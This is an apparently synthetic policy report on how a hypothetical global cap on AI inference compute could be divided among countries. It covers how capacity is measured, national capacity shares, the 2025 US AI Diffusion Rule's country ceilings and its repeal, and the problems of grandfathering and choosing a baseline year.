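# How to divide a global cap on AI inference among countries

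## What would an inference cap divide, and who holds the capacity now?

Inference, which companies often call "serving", is the work of running a trained AI model to answer requests. Chips in a data center compute each reply and are then free for the next request. Training, which builds the model, uses the same kind of chip. A global inference cap would be an agreed limit on the world's total computing capacity for inference. Each state would receive a national share, the part of that capacity it may use or permit others to use. It could hand out its share as permits, each a right to run one unit of serving capacity for a set period.

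No global cap on AI inference is in force, and searches have turned up no published formula for dividing one among countries. The nearest thing to national quotas so far is a set of American chip ceilings that differed by country, but these were part of an export rule that one government wrote alone. Dividing a cap would therefore have to start from general principles, and four are obvious candidates. Shares could follow each country's existing capacity (a rule known as grandfathering), its population, its economic output, or its need. Any of these would first require deciding what counts as a unit, which country each unit belongs to, and which baseline year's figures set the shares.

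### What a unit of serving capacity is

AI chips differ widely in speed, so a cap needs a common measure. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's performance with that of the H100, a processor Nvidia launched in 2022 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). In March 2025, Colossus, a supercomputer built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 Nvidia chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts its hardware cost at $7 billion and its power needs at 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, put the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. If that total is divided into 100 units, each unit is about one Colossus as it stood in early 2025.

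Estimates of total capacity go out of date quickly. The Decoder's figure of 15 million dates from January 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that about 60 giant sites, running or under construction, totaled about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed capacity. That would imply a world total near 44 million, though the unfinished sites probably inflate it. A unit defined as one percent of the total stays usable as these estimates change, because it measures a share and grows with the stock until the cap takes effect.

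The measure compares chips by peak arithmetic speed, but how fast a chip answers requests also depends on its memory. Two chips with the same rating can therefore produce different numbers of replies per second. A treaty would have to fix a conversion rate for each chip model, and every rate would favor some countries' chips over others'.

Deciding what counts as serving is harder. The same chip can train a model and answer customers on the same day, so an inspector cannot measure serving capacity by counting hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) contains the most detailed accounting scheme so far. It proposes that AI companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into categories and let an independent auditor check the result. The category "serving customers" covers requests that arrive through a website, a desktop program or an interface for other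 software. A separate category, "internal inference", covers a company's own use of models to evaluate them, write its code or generate practice attempts for further training.

Their illustrative company uses 19 percent of its computing to serve customers, 4 percent to run classifiers that check for misuse, 64 percent for research that makes models more capable, and 4 percent for other research, and leaves 7 percent idle. Under a cap that counted only customer requests, the company would need permits for 19 percent of its capacity. Counting the misuse classifiers, which customer traffic makes necessary, would raise that to 23 percent, and also counting the idle chips, some of which are spares, would raise it to 30 percent. If internal use were exempt, a state close to its ceiling would have an incentive to reclassify a ministry's chatbot as internal, and an auditor would need the logs to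 challenge that.

### Proposals that come near a cap

Most proposals for AI treaties limit one training run or one cluster of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. The limits are either a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), which suits a training run, or a speed in operations per second (FLOP/s), which suits a cluster. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, proposed limits on cluster speed in 2025.

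A speed limit of this kind applies to inference, because it covers clusters that serve users, but it does not limit the total. Colossus reached 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s with 200,000 chips, so one H100 contributes about 10^15. Suppose a treaty allowed no cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s. A site could then hold about 100,000 H100s, and the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would fit into 200 such sites, of which one rich country could own 150. Every country would face the same rule, and none would need a quota. A cap on total inference would have to be divided among countries, because each unit one country used would be unavailable to the others.

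Two other proposals in the comparison would cap chip production, which would slow the growth of the world total but not determine where the new chips should go. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only how inspectors could enforce limits by tracking chips, monitoring declared sites and finding hidden ones. They set aside sovereignty and commerce, including how to divide capacity among countries.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that doubles as a policy recommendation, comes closer. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the world delays it until 2040. The plan limits total compute and sells permits at auction. Like an inference cap, this limit applies to a worldwide total, but it is much broader because it covers training as well as serving.

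Larsen and Dean, who also belong to the AI Futures Project, would instead expand serving. Their proposal of November 2026 restricts research that makes models more capable and moves the freed chips to other work. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing while customer serving rises from 19 to 51 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent ceiling on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI improving AI, by about a year. An inference cap would shrink the category they want to expand, and adopting both limits at once would leave many chips with no legal use. Their logs could still help enforce either policy, because they would show how much computing a company uses for research and how much for serving customers.

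### Which country a unit counts against

Consider a hypothetical data center in the United Arab Emirates that an American company owns and that answers requests from people in India. If it has a capacity of one unit, then when it switches on, that unit has to count against the share of one of the three countries. The example is plausible. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled the finances of data centers in different countries and ranked the United States and the Emirates highest, largely because big projects move fastest there.

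Counting by location would count this inference against the Emirates' allowance. A chip is in one place at a time, and the state that controls the site can send inspectors or cut the power. Outsiders can also check by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The drawback is that the Emirates would use up their own allowance serving Indian users and earning revenue for an American company. Pilz and colleagues warn that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, since many of the systems they list are open to remote customers.

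If chip ownership determined whose share inference counted against, inference on American-owned chips would count against the United States, even when the chips were abroad. Epoch AI, which tracks chip ownership, notes that a company may build data centers outside the country where it is headquartered. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss-headquartered companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain and Swiss territory to only one, while Vietnam's companies hold one position and its territory hosts four. The report adds that neither connection alone establishes government control. This weakens the case for counting whatever a country's companies own against its share. Epoch AI also reports that most leading AI developers do not own the chips on which they train and serve models, so a French developer renting from an American cloud company would use part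 of the American share.

The remaining option is to count the inference against India's share, because the users live there. This comes nearest to the ordinary idea of a fair share, since it follows the people who get the answers. It also matches how the technology has spread. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports users in nearly 150 countries and infrastructure that the United States and China largely control. But it is hard to attribute use to the right country. Larsen and Dean would have companies record the user behind each job, and an auditor could sort such records by country, but the direct customer is not always the person served. If a firm in Bangalore builds a tutoring service on the model and sells it in Kenya, the log lists an Indian customer. Anyone who routes traffic through another country would make the count less accurate still.

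Counting chips by user instead of by location makes China's present holding larger. Epoch AI notes that current American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, subject to some restrictions. A count by location assigns the chips they use there to the host country, such as Malaysia or Japan, and so leaves them out of China's holding.

The choice also changes what a share is worth to a poor country. If inference is counted where the user is, a country with a large share and no data centers can let its people use models that run abroad. If it is counted where the machines are, the share is a right to host machines, which is useful only if someone is willing to put them there. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, suggests that many would not be. In its model of 85 countries, the cost of producing computing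 differs by only 12 to 20 percent, because most of that cost is hardware, which has a single world price. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can therefore cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. A location-based share could go unused in the very countries the formula was meant to help.

Counting by user is therefore arguably the fairest method, but counting by location has the best data and is the easiest to inspect. The common table counts by location because the newest figures are by location.

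### What the figures on present capacity show

The sources agree well on the American share. Manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show where the chips go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these records with data on domestic production and finds that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. These figures count deliveries rather than chips in use, but the difference should be small because capacity has grown so fast that nearly all of today's stock is recent. A Taiwanese news report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the American share of new capacity in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent.

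Earlier estimates used a different method and gave similar results. Pilz and colleagues assembled public data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found 75 percent of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China as of March 2025. Their sample covers only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, though they believe the distribution is broadly representative. Epoch AI published nearly identical shares for May 2025, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite. These figures all come from one line of data, so their agreement adds little confidence. The customs records are a better check, and they also support this distribution.

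Counting by owner gives a similar number for a different reason. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Other American companies, such as xAI, also own some, so the American share by ownership must exceed 71 percent.

China is where the estimates diverge, and much of the divergence comes from the choice of yardstick.

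| What the estimate counts | United States (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of chips delivered since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72 | about 10 |
| Performance of known supercomputers, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | about 75 | 15 |
| Number of chips (何) | – | 18 |

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, also estimates China's share, at about 11 percent measured by electric power and about 5 percent in H100-equivalents. The second figure is lower because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. Counting chips also overstates China's share, because China relies more on slower chips, partly as a result of export controls. Performance is the right measure for a cap on serving, which rules out the 18 and 11 percent figures.

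The estimates still range from 5 to 15 percent, partly because of smuggling. The lowest figure comes from an owner ledger that omits chips brought into China in breach of export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use that ledger, attribute 1.12 million of 20.2 million chips to China, or 5.5 percent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to China's count in the ledger gives about 1.8 million, close to 9 percent of the total and near the customs-based figure of 10 percent.

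The 15 percent from early 2025 may have been right at the time, or the sample may have included a larger share of China's systems than of America's. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used similar cluster data up to July 2025 and warned that the Chinese entries cover only verified systems and should be treated as lower bounds. Ten percent is a fair central figure, though the true share could well be higher or lower.

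Europe's share is small by any count. Europe 2031 assumes about 5 percent for the continent, down from the 6 to 7 percent that analysts reported for early 2025. This includes Britain and Norway, which are outside the European Union. If they hold a fifth of Europe's capacity, the Union has about 4 percent. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that runs Anthropic's models.

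Figures for the other rows are much less reliable. One widely available ranking, TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, places the Emirates second in the world. But it also credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, about twice the world total in Epoch's May 2026 count, so the ranking almost certainly includes unbuilt sites.

Europe 2031 lists 8.5 gigawatts of very large announced projects in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, 5 in India and 2.5 in Brazil. It lists no very large projects in sub-Saharan Africa. It expects world capacity to reach about 370 gigawatts in 2031. If developers built all the listed projects, those in the Gulf would make up 2.3 percent of that total, those in India 1.4 percent and those in Brazil 0.7 percent.

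### The common table

The table below sets the cap at 100 units, equal to the world's present AI capacity, so one unit is 1% of that capacity. The figures for India, the Gulf, Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa are assumptions. Those for India, the Gulf and Brazil are slightly below what the announced giant projects would give them in 2031, so they may overstate what all three have today. Epoch's database of chip imports is the obvious place to look for better figures.

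The population and output columns are rounded shares for 2025, in line with United Nations and International Monetary Fund estimates. Market GDP converts each country's output at market exchange rates. PPP (purchasing power parity) GDP adjusts for local prices, which gives more weight to countries where goods and services are cheap.

| | AI capacity (units) | Range or basis | Population (%) | Market GDP (%) | PPP GDP (%) |
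|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 72–75 | 4.2 | 26 | 15 |
| China | 10 | 5–15 | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| European Union | 4 | 3–5 | 5.5 | 18 | 14 |
| India | 1 | assumed | 18 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | 2 | assumed | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Brazil | 0.5 | assumed | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | assumed | 15 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Rest of the world | 10.4 | remainder | 37 | 30 | 35 |

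Columns may not add up to 100 because of rounding. A formula that gives a row fewer units than it has in the capacity column imposes a cut, and one that gives it more leaves room to grow. The United States, with 72 units and 4.2 percent of the world's people, is the clearest example of an incumbent, a country whose share of capacity far exceeds its share of population.

India, Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa belong to the Global South, the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. China has its own row because its position is very different from theirs. Sub-Saharan Africa has only a tenth of a unit, so a floor (a guaranteed minimum share for each country) could matter more there than the rest of the formula.

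The last row combines Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea with Indonesia, Pakistan, Mexico and Egypt, so an average result for it describes none of them. Its capacity figure is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total, so it absorbs every error in them. Some of those errors are visible in the trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, so some chips counted in the last row may be in China.

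The capacity column is also only a proxy for serving capacity, because no country-by-country count of serving alone is available. It covers all AI computing, including training and research. It would still give the right shares if every country used the same fraction of its chips to serve users. That is unlikely, since most of the leading developers are American and, if they resemble Larsen and Dean's example, put more of their computing into research than into serving customers. If, for illustration, American chips spent 40 percent of their time serving and chips elsewhere spent 60 percent, the American share of serving would be about 63 percent. The bias could be smaller, because frontier developers probably do not use most of the world's AI computing, as Epoch AI argues, and much of the rest goes into products such as search. A reasonable range for the first row is therefore 60 to 75 units,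 and the table uses the measured figure of 72.

The choice of baseline year would also change these numbers. In September 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, predicted that the United States would have 80 percent of the world's computing power by 2028, as IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026) reported. Europe 2031 expects the American share to drop slightly below 70 percent by 2031, with China at about 15 percent. Neither forecast is reliable, because Bessent was making a political case about competition with China and Europe 2031 relies on announced projects that may never open. Together they suggest that the year negotiators choose could change the American share by about ten percentage points.

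A cap at today's total would also become much more restrictive within a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and Stanford HAI estimates that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the stock kept growing at that rate, a country allotted its present number of units would lose nothing at first, but after a year it would have less than a third of the capacity it could otherwise have expected.

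## What happened when the United States set chip ceilings country by country?

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden presidency, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, published a rule that gave about 150 countries a numerical ceiling on the advanced AI chips they could import. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is usually called the AI Diffusion Framework or Diffusion Rule. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 a new administration announced that it would drop the rule.

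BIS set the ceilings to control training. In its press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. Officials also feared that chips sold elsewhere would end up in China. BIS put no new limit on using American models from abroad through apps or programming interfaces. Users in a country at its ceiling could therefore still send as many requests as they liked to a model running in Virginia, and an inference cap would have to limit those requests.

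### Three groups of countries and one ceiling

BIS sorted the world into three groups. The first held the United States and 18 others: Canada, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could generally buy the best chips without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The most restricted group held the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 of them, plus Macau. BIS would presume that it should deny any application to ship chips there. Everyone else fell into a middle group, including India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland and Yemen.

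The United States measured the ceilings in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Each country in the middle group could receive a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. That is 49,901 H100s, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

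BIS would normally approve licenses until a country reached its ceiling and then refuse them. Every application had to include a purchase order for actual chips, and licenses would generally lapse after a year. These rules would have made it hard for a company to hoard its country's allowance. Chips that failed or left the country would stop counting toward the ceiling. BIS also promised to publish running totals for each country. A negotiated cap would need similar rules, and these are among the few that anyone has drafted in detail.

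A country could get more chips than its ceiling allowed in several ways. If its government gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could double the ceiling to about 100,000 H100s. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer per year, needed no license and did not count against the ceiling. A company that passed a security review could also become a "national validated end user", with a separate allowance in each country where it built data centers. That allowance, which did not count against the ceiling either, began at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to 5.06 billion in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. By 2027, two such companies could have brought a single country nearly 13 times as much computing power as its ceiling allowed.

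BIS based the companies' allowance on the size of the clusters used to train the largest models, and set it about 12 months behind the size it expected frontier training to require. BIS did not consider a country's population or how much computing its people were likely to use.

Cloud companies from the first group that held a "universal" authorization could build data centers abroad without separate licenses. They could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing outside the first group and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's own ceiling. The limits on cloud companies rose with their total computing, while the ceilings on countries stayed fixed until the end of 2027.

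### The same ceiling for India and Estonia

Every country in the middle group, including India and Estonia, had the same ceiling. For India, with about 1.46 billion people, that came to one H100 for every 29,000 people. For Estonia, with about 1.37 million, it came to one for every 27, so Estonia's allowance per person was more than a thousand times India's. Relative to economic output, Estonia's allowance was still about 90 times India's, because India's economy is about 90 times larger.

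Estonia and India had the same ceiling of 50,000 H100s, though only India was likely to want that many. An equal ceiling restricts countries with large plans and gives the rest an allowance they will probably not use. CSIS judged that Malaysia would lose most. Its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of that built to suit the newest Nvidia chips. At the power consumption of xAI's Colossus, 50,000 H100s need about 75 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the capacity built for those chips. Malaysia could have hosted more only through validated companies and foreign cloud firms.

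The table below converts the ceilings into the units of the common table, where one unit is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The last column shows a 100-unit cap split equally among the 193 members of the United Nations.

| | Capacity now (units) | Ceiling under the 2025 rule (units) | Equal share per state (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | none | 0.5 |
| China | 10 | 0 (refusal presumed) | 0.5 |
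| European Union | 4 | none for 10 members; 4.2 in total for the other 17 | 14 |
| India | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brazil | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | about 10 | 25 |
| Rest of the world | 10.4 | mixed | 58 |

The ceilings shown leave out small orders, validated companies and foreign cloud firms. Sub-Saharan Africa does well under both formulas because it has 48 states, 41 of which were in the middle group, while India does badly because it is one state. An equal split gives more to regions with more states, so it is a poor basis for most of a cap, though an equal amount per state could still serve as a floor for very small countries.

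The ceilings also did not divide up a worldwide total. The middle group's ceilings added up to about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, but world capacity was only about 4 million when BIS published the rule, if it grew 3.3-fold a year as Stanford HAI estimates. Because one country's ceiling did not depend on what another received, BIS never had to take a unit from one country to give it to another, which is the hard part of sharing out a cap.

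The United States, the largest holder, also set no ceiling for itself, and the requirement that American companies keep half their computing at home pushed its share up. A negotiated cap would require the largest holder to accept a limit, and this episode gives no evidence about whether it would.

### Why the ceiling bought fewer chips each year

A fixed ceiling in total processing performance (TPP) allows fewer chips as chips get faster. CSIS calculated that 790 million TPP would allow 49,901 H100s, 21,987 of the later B200s or 13,192 GB300s, and estimated that it would allow about 6,400 of a typical 2027 chip. CSIS took this as evidence that the ceilings would become more restrictive than they looked.

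Measured in TPP, 13,192 GB300s do as much computing as 49,901 H100s, so the country has lost nothing in absolute terms, and it will probably spend less on electricity. It has lost ground relative to other countries, because its allowance stays fixed while the world's stock grows. An allowance of a quarter of a unit in May 2026 would have been worth about 0.08 units a year later if the world's stock had kept growing 3.3-fold. Percentage shares like those in the common table would avoid this, but somebody would have to recalculate each country's allowance in TPP whenever the total changed.

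Like the H100-equivalent, TPP is a weak measure of serving capacity because it ignores memory. The H200, a later version of the H100, has the same TPP but roughly 40 percent more memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip reads its memory. A country that filled its ceiling with H200s could have served more users than one that filled it with H100s. BIS later accounted for this in China's case by limiting both TPP and memory bandwidth.

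### Who objected

The sorting of countries into groups caused at least as much offense as the size of the ceilings. BIS put Poland, Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia in the middle group, although all four are NATO members and strong supporters of American security policy, and CSIS expected them to feel bitterly slighted. Greece and Portugal were also outside the first group. Seventeen EU countries had ceilings and ten did not, although goods move freely within the EU's single market. The first group was for countries whose own export controls Washington trusted, and a government could fail that test without having done anything hostile.

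India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates had all based their plans for an AI industry on getting more chips. Defenders of the rule answered that few countries in the middle group were serious contenders in AI, and that the first group already had more than 75 percent of AI data center capacity. CSIS replied that telling a country it is unlikely to win is very different from forbidding it to try. This objection would apply to any formula that locked in present shares. CSIS also warned that countries in the middle group might build a technology base independent of both Washington and Beijing.

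Among companies, Oracle was the most vocal. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, published three blog posts on the subject between December 2024 and February 2025. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have broken the 7 percent limit. Washington was worried partly because of Malaysia's other customers. CSIS reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027.

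The ceilings stood to benefit parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, which had previously needed a license for any advanced chip, with no promise of approval. A ceiling gave them a quantity they could count on, and CSIS expected the Emirates, which had faced case-by-case review, to welcome the clarity. A government's reaction to a quota evidently depends on what it had before, and India was losing open access. Most states negotiating a cap on inference would be in India's position, because no limit on inference exists today.

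### From national ceilings to licenses by customer

The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind and replace the rule. The announcement followed protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No country ever reached its ceiling under an enforced rule, so the episode provides no evidence on whether inspectors could have enforced the ceilings, but it does show how easily one government can undo a rule it made alone.

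The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to weigh for themselves the risk of ignoring rules that were formally in force. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026 still included instructions for calculating TPP for countries with an allocation. Older controls also continued to apply. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that exporters still needed a license to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

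BIS submitted the promised replacement to the White House for review as a final rule on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Meanwhile, BIS had reopened sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider applications to sell China the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance case by case, instead of presuming refusal as before. For each product, the rule caps the total TPP shipped to China and Macau at 50 percent of the TPP shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale there. The exporter must also show that American buyers will face no delay.

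This rule took effect on January 15, 2026 and appears to be still in force in December, since Morrison Foerster does not list it among the changes BIS made in November. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. According to Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), President Trump also imposed a 25 percent duty on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to another country, and the chips must pass through an American laboratory for testing before export.

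A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, estimates that the 50 percent limit allows about 900,000 H200s. That is 4.5 units of the common table and 18 times the ceiling that the Diffusion Rule would have given India. Actual shipments may be far below this upper limit, but China still went from the prohibited group to a larger allowance than any middle-group country's basic ceiling. The ratio is more flexible than a flat number because the allowance grows as American purchases grow. But it limits China to half as many of each chip as the United States buys, and the allowance stops growing once American customers move on to a newer model. Few states would sign a treaty that tied their limit to a rival's purchases.

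In November 2026 BIS finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster lists two parts that survive, an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, but does not list the national ceilings. The new rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. It also restores earlier license requirements for other countries, including China.

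The change most relevant to an inference cap restricts remote use. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centers count as one. The rule applies wherever the machines are, so an operator in Malaysia has to track how much of its capacity serves companies headquartered in China. A cap that counted inference by the user's nationality would need the same records for every nationality, and operators would have to share them with more than one government.

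## What if national shares follow existing capacity?

The American chip ceilings ignored how many chips a country already had, which is how India and Estonia came to have the same limit. Grandfathering considers nothing else. It gives each country the same proportion of the cap that it had of the world's capacity in a baseline year:

share = cap × (the country's baseline capacity ÷ the world's baseline capacity)

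If the cap equals today's total of 100 units, the formula allocates the amounts in the capacity column of the common table, including 72 units for the United States, 10 for China and 0.1 for sub-Saharan Africa. No country has to switch off a chip. If negotiators set the cap at 80 units, the formula multiplies every allocation by 0.8.

| | Capacity now (units) | Share of an 80-unit cap | Units lost | H100-equivalents per million people after the cut |
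|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 57.6 | 14.4 | 33,000 |
| China | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1,100 |
| European Union | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1,400 |
| India | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 110 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 6,500 |
| Brazil | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 380 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 13 |
| Rest of the world | 10.4 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 550 |

Every country and region in the table loses a fifth of its capacity. The United States gives up 14.4 units, more than China and the European Union now have combined, but keeps its 72 percent share of the total. Its capacity per person remains about 2,600 times that of sub-Saharan Africa.

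If every country cuts its present capacity by 20 percent, those that planned to grow fastest lose the largest share of their planned capacity. A country that would have doubled its chips ends up with 60 percent less than it expected, and one that would have grown fivefold ends up with 84 percent less. Fast-growing countries therefore have the most to gain from arguing about the baseline.

### Choosing the baseline

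National shares would depend on the baseline year. If the Treasury Secretary's forecast of an 80 percent American share by 2028 came true, a 2028 baseline would give the United States 64 units of an 80-unit cap instead of 57.6. The extra 6.4 units are more than twice what India, the Gulf, Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa would hold combined.

Averaging over several years is a common way to keep one unrepresentative year from setting a country's share, but when world capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, two ways of averaging give quite different results. If a country has no chips for two years and 3 percent of the world's capacity in the third, the mean of its yearly shares is 1 percent. Dividing its total capacity over the three years by the world's total gives about 2.2 percent, because the last year makes up more than 70 percent of the world's total.

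Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count half-built sites. Counting only working chips would hurt countries whose big projects are still under construction, such as India and the Gulf states, while counting contracts would include sites that may never open. The ranking that credits the United States with twice the world's actual capacity illustrates how counting contracts could inflate a country's total. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, made an allowance for plants already under construction.

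China's smuggled chips pose an odder problem. Epoch AI's median estimate for them is 3.3 units, which would entitle China to about 2.6 units of an 80-unit cap. To claim that share, China would have to show inspectors hardware that its companies obtained in breach of American export controls, and the United States would have to sign a treaty that rewarded the breach.

The Kyoto Protocol is the best-known case of a baseline set in a past year. Governments agreed in 1997 that industrialized countries would limit their greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 to a percentage of their 1990 level. The figure was 92 percent for the European Union, 94 for Japan and 100 for Russia and Ukraine. Every allowance started from a country's own past emissions, but Kyoto was not pure grandfathering because governments bargained over the percentages.

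The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and Russian industry shrank. By the time the Kyoto Protocol's limits applied, Russia emitted about a third less than in 1990. Its allowance for the five years was about 16.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and its emissions were about 11 billion. The surplus of between 5 and 6 billion tonnes was more than the whole European Union then emitted in a year, and almost none of it came from climate policy. Critics called it "hot air". The protocol also let former communist countries choose an earlier base, when their heavy industry was still running. Poland chose 1988, and Hungary chose the average of 1985 to 1987.

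Similarly, if American cloud companies moved their chips out of the Emirates after the baseline year, the Emirates would keep permits for machines that were no longer there. But a fixed baseline year is more likely to shut out newcomers. Governments agreed on the Kyoto treaty seven years after its base year, whereas world chip capacity has lately grown more than tenfold in two years. A country that began building last year would get almost nothing under a baseline two years old.

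### Building before the date

A future baseline would be more up to date, but it would reward anyone for building capacity before that date. Suppose that governments announce in 2027 that capacity at the end of 2029 will determine each country's share of an 80-unit cap, and that the world has 100 units at the time.

India has 1 unit and can expect a share of 0.8 units. If it builds one more and nobody else builds, it has 2 units out of 101 and its share rises to 1.58, a lasting gain of almost 0.8. If the United States adds the one unit instead, it has 73 out of 101 and its share rises to 57.8, a gain of only about 0.2, because a large holder's new chips mostly dilute its own share. The incentive per chip is strongest for small countries with money, such as the Gulf states.

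If every country doubles its capacity, the world has 200 units, and India, with 2 of them, gets the same 0.8 it would have had if no country had built anything. At the hardware price of Colossus, about $7 billion a unit, the extra 100 units cost about $700 billion. The world must then idle 60 percent of its chips to stay under the cap, instead of 20 percent. Countries that cannot afford to build end up with less than before. If sub-Saharan Africa stays at a tenth of a unit while the others double, its share falls from 0.08 to 0.04.

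The allowance would also outlast the chips, which become obsolete within several years, because a fixed share would not expire. A government could therefore profit by buying the cheapest chips that score well on peak speed, even if they were poor at serving users. Basing shares on capacity at a past date removes this incentive, provided that nobody anticipated the date. But once talks on a cap begin, governments have reason to start building before negotiators propose a date.

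### Running chips to keep a share

Shares could instead follow recent use, recalculated every year. This is fairer to newcomers. It also means a country that leaves a chip idle this year gets a smaller allowance next year.

If better software let India serve all its users with 0.6 units instead of 0.8, it could switch off the spare 0.2. But if every other country used its full allowance, India's next share would be 0.6 of the 79.8 units in use. That would give it about 0.6 units of the 80-unit cap, and the allowance it saved would go to other countries. India would do better to keep the chips running on requests that nobody needs answered. The job logs that Larsen and Dean propose could show an auditor that a chip was serving requests, but could hardly show whether the requests were worth serving.

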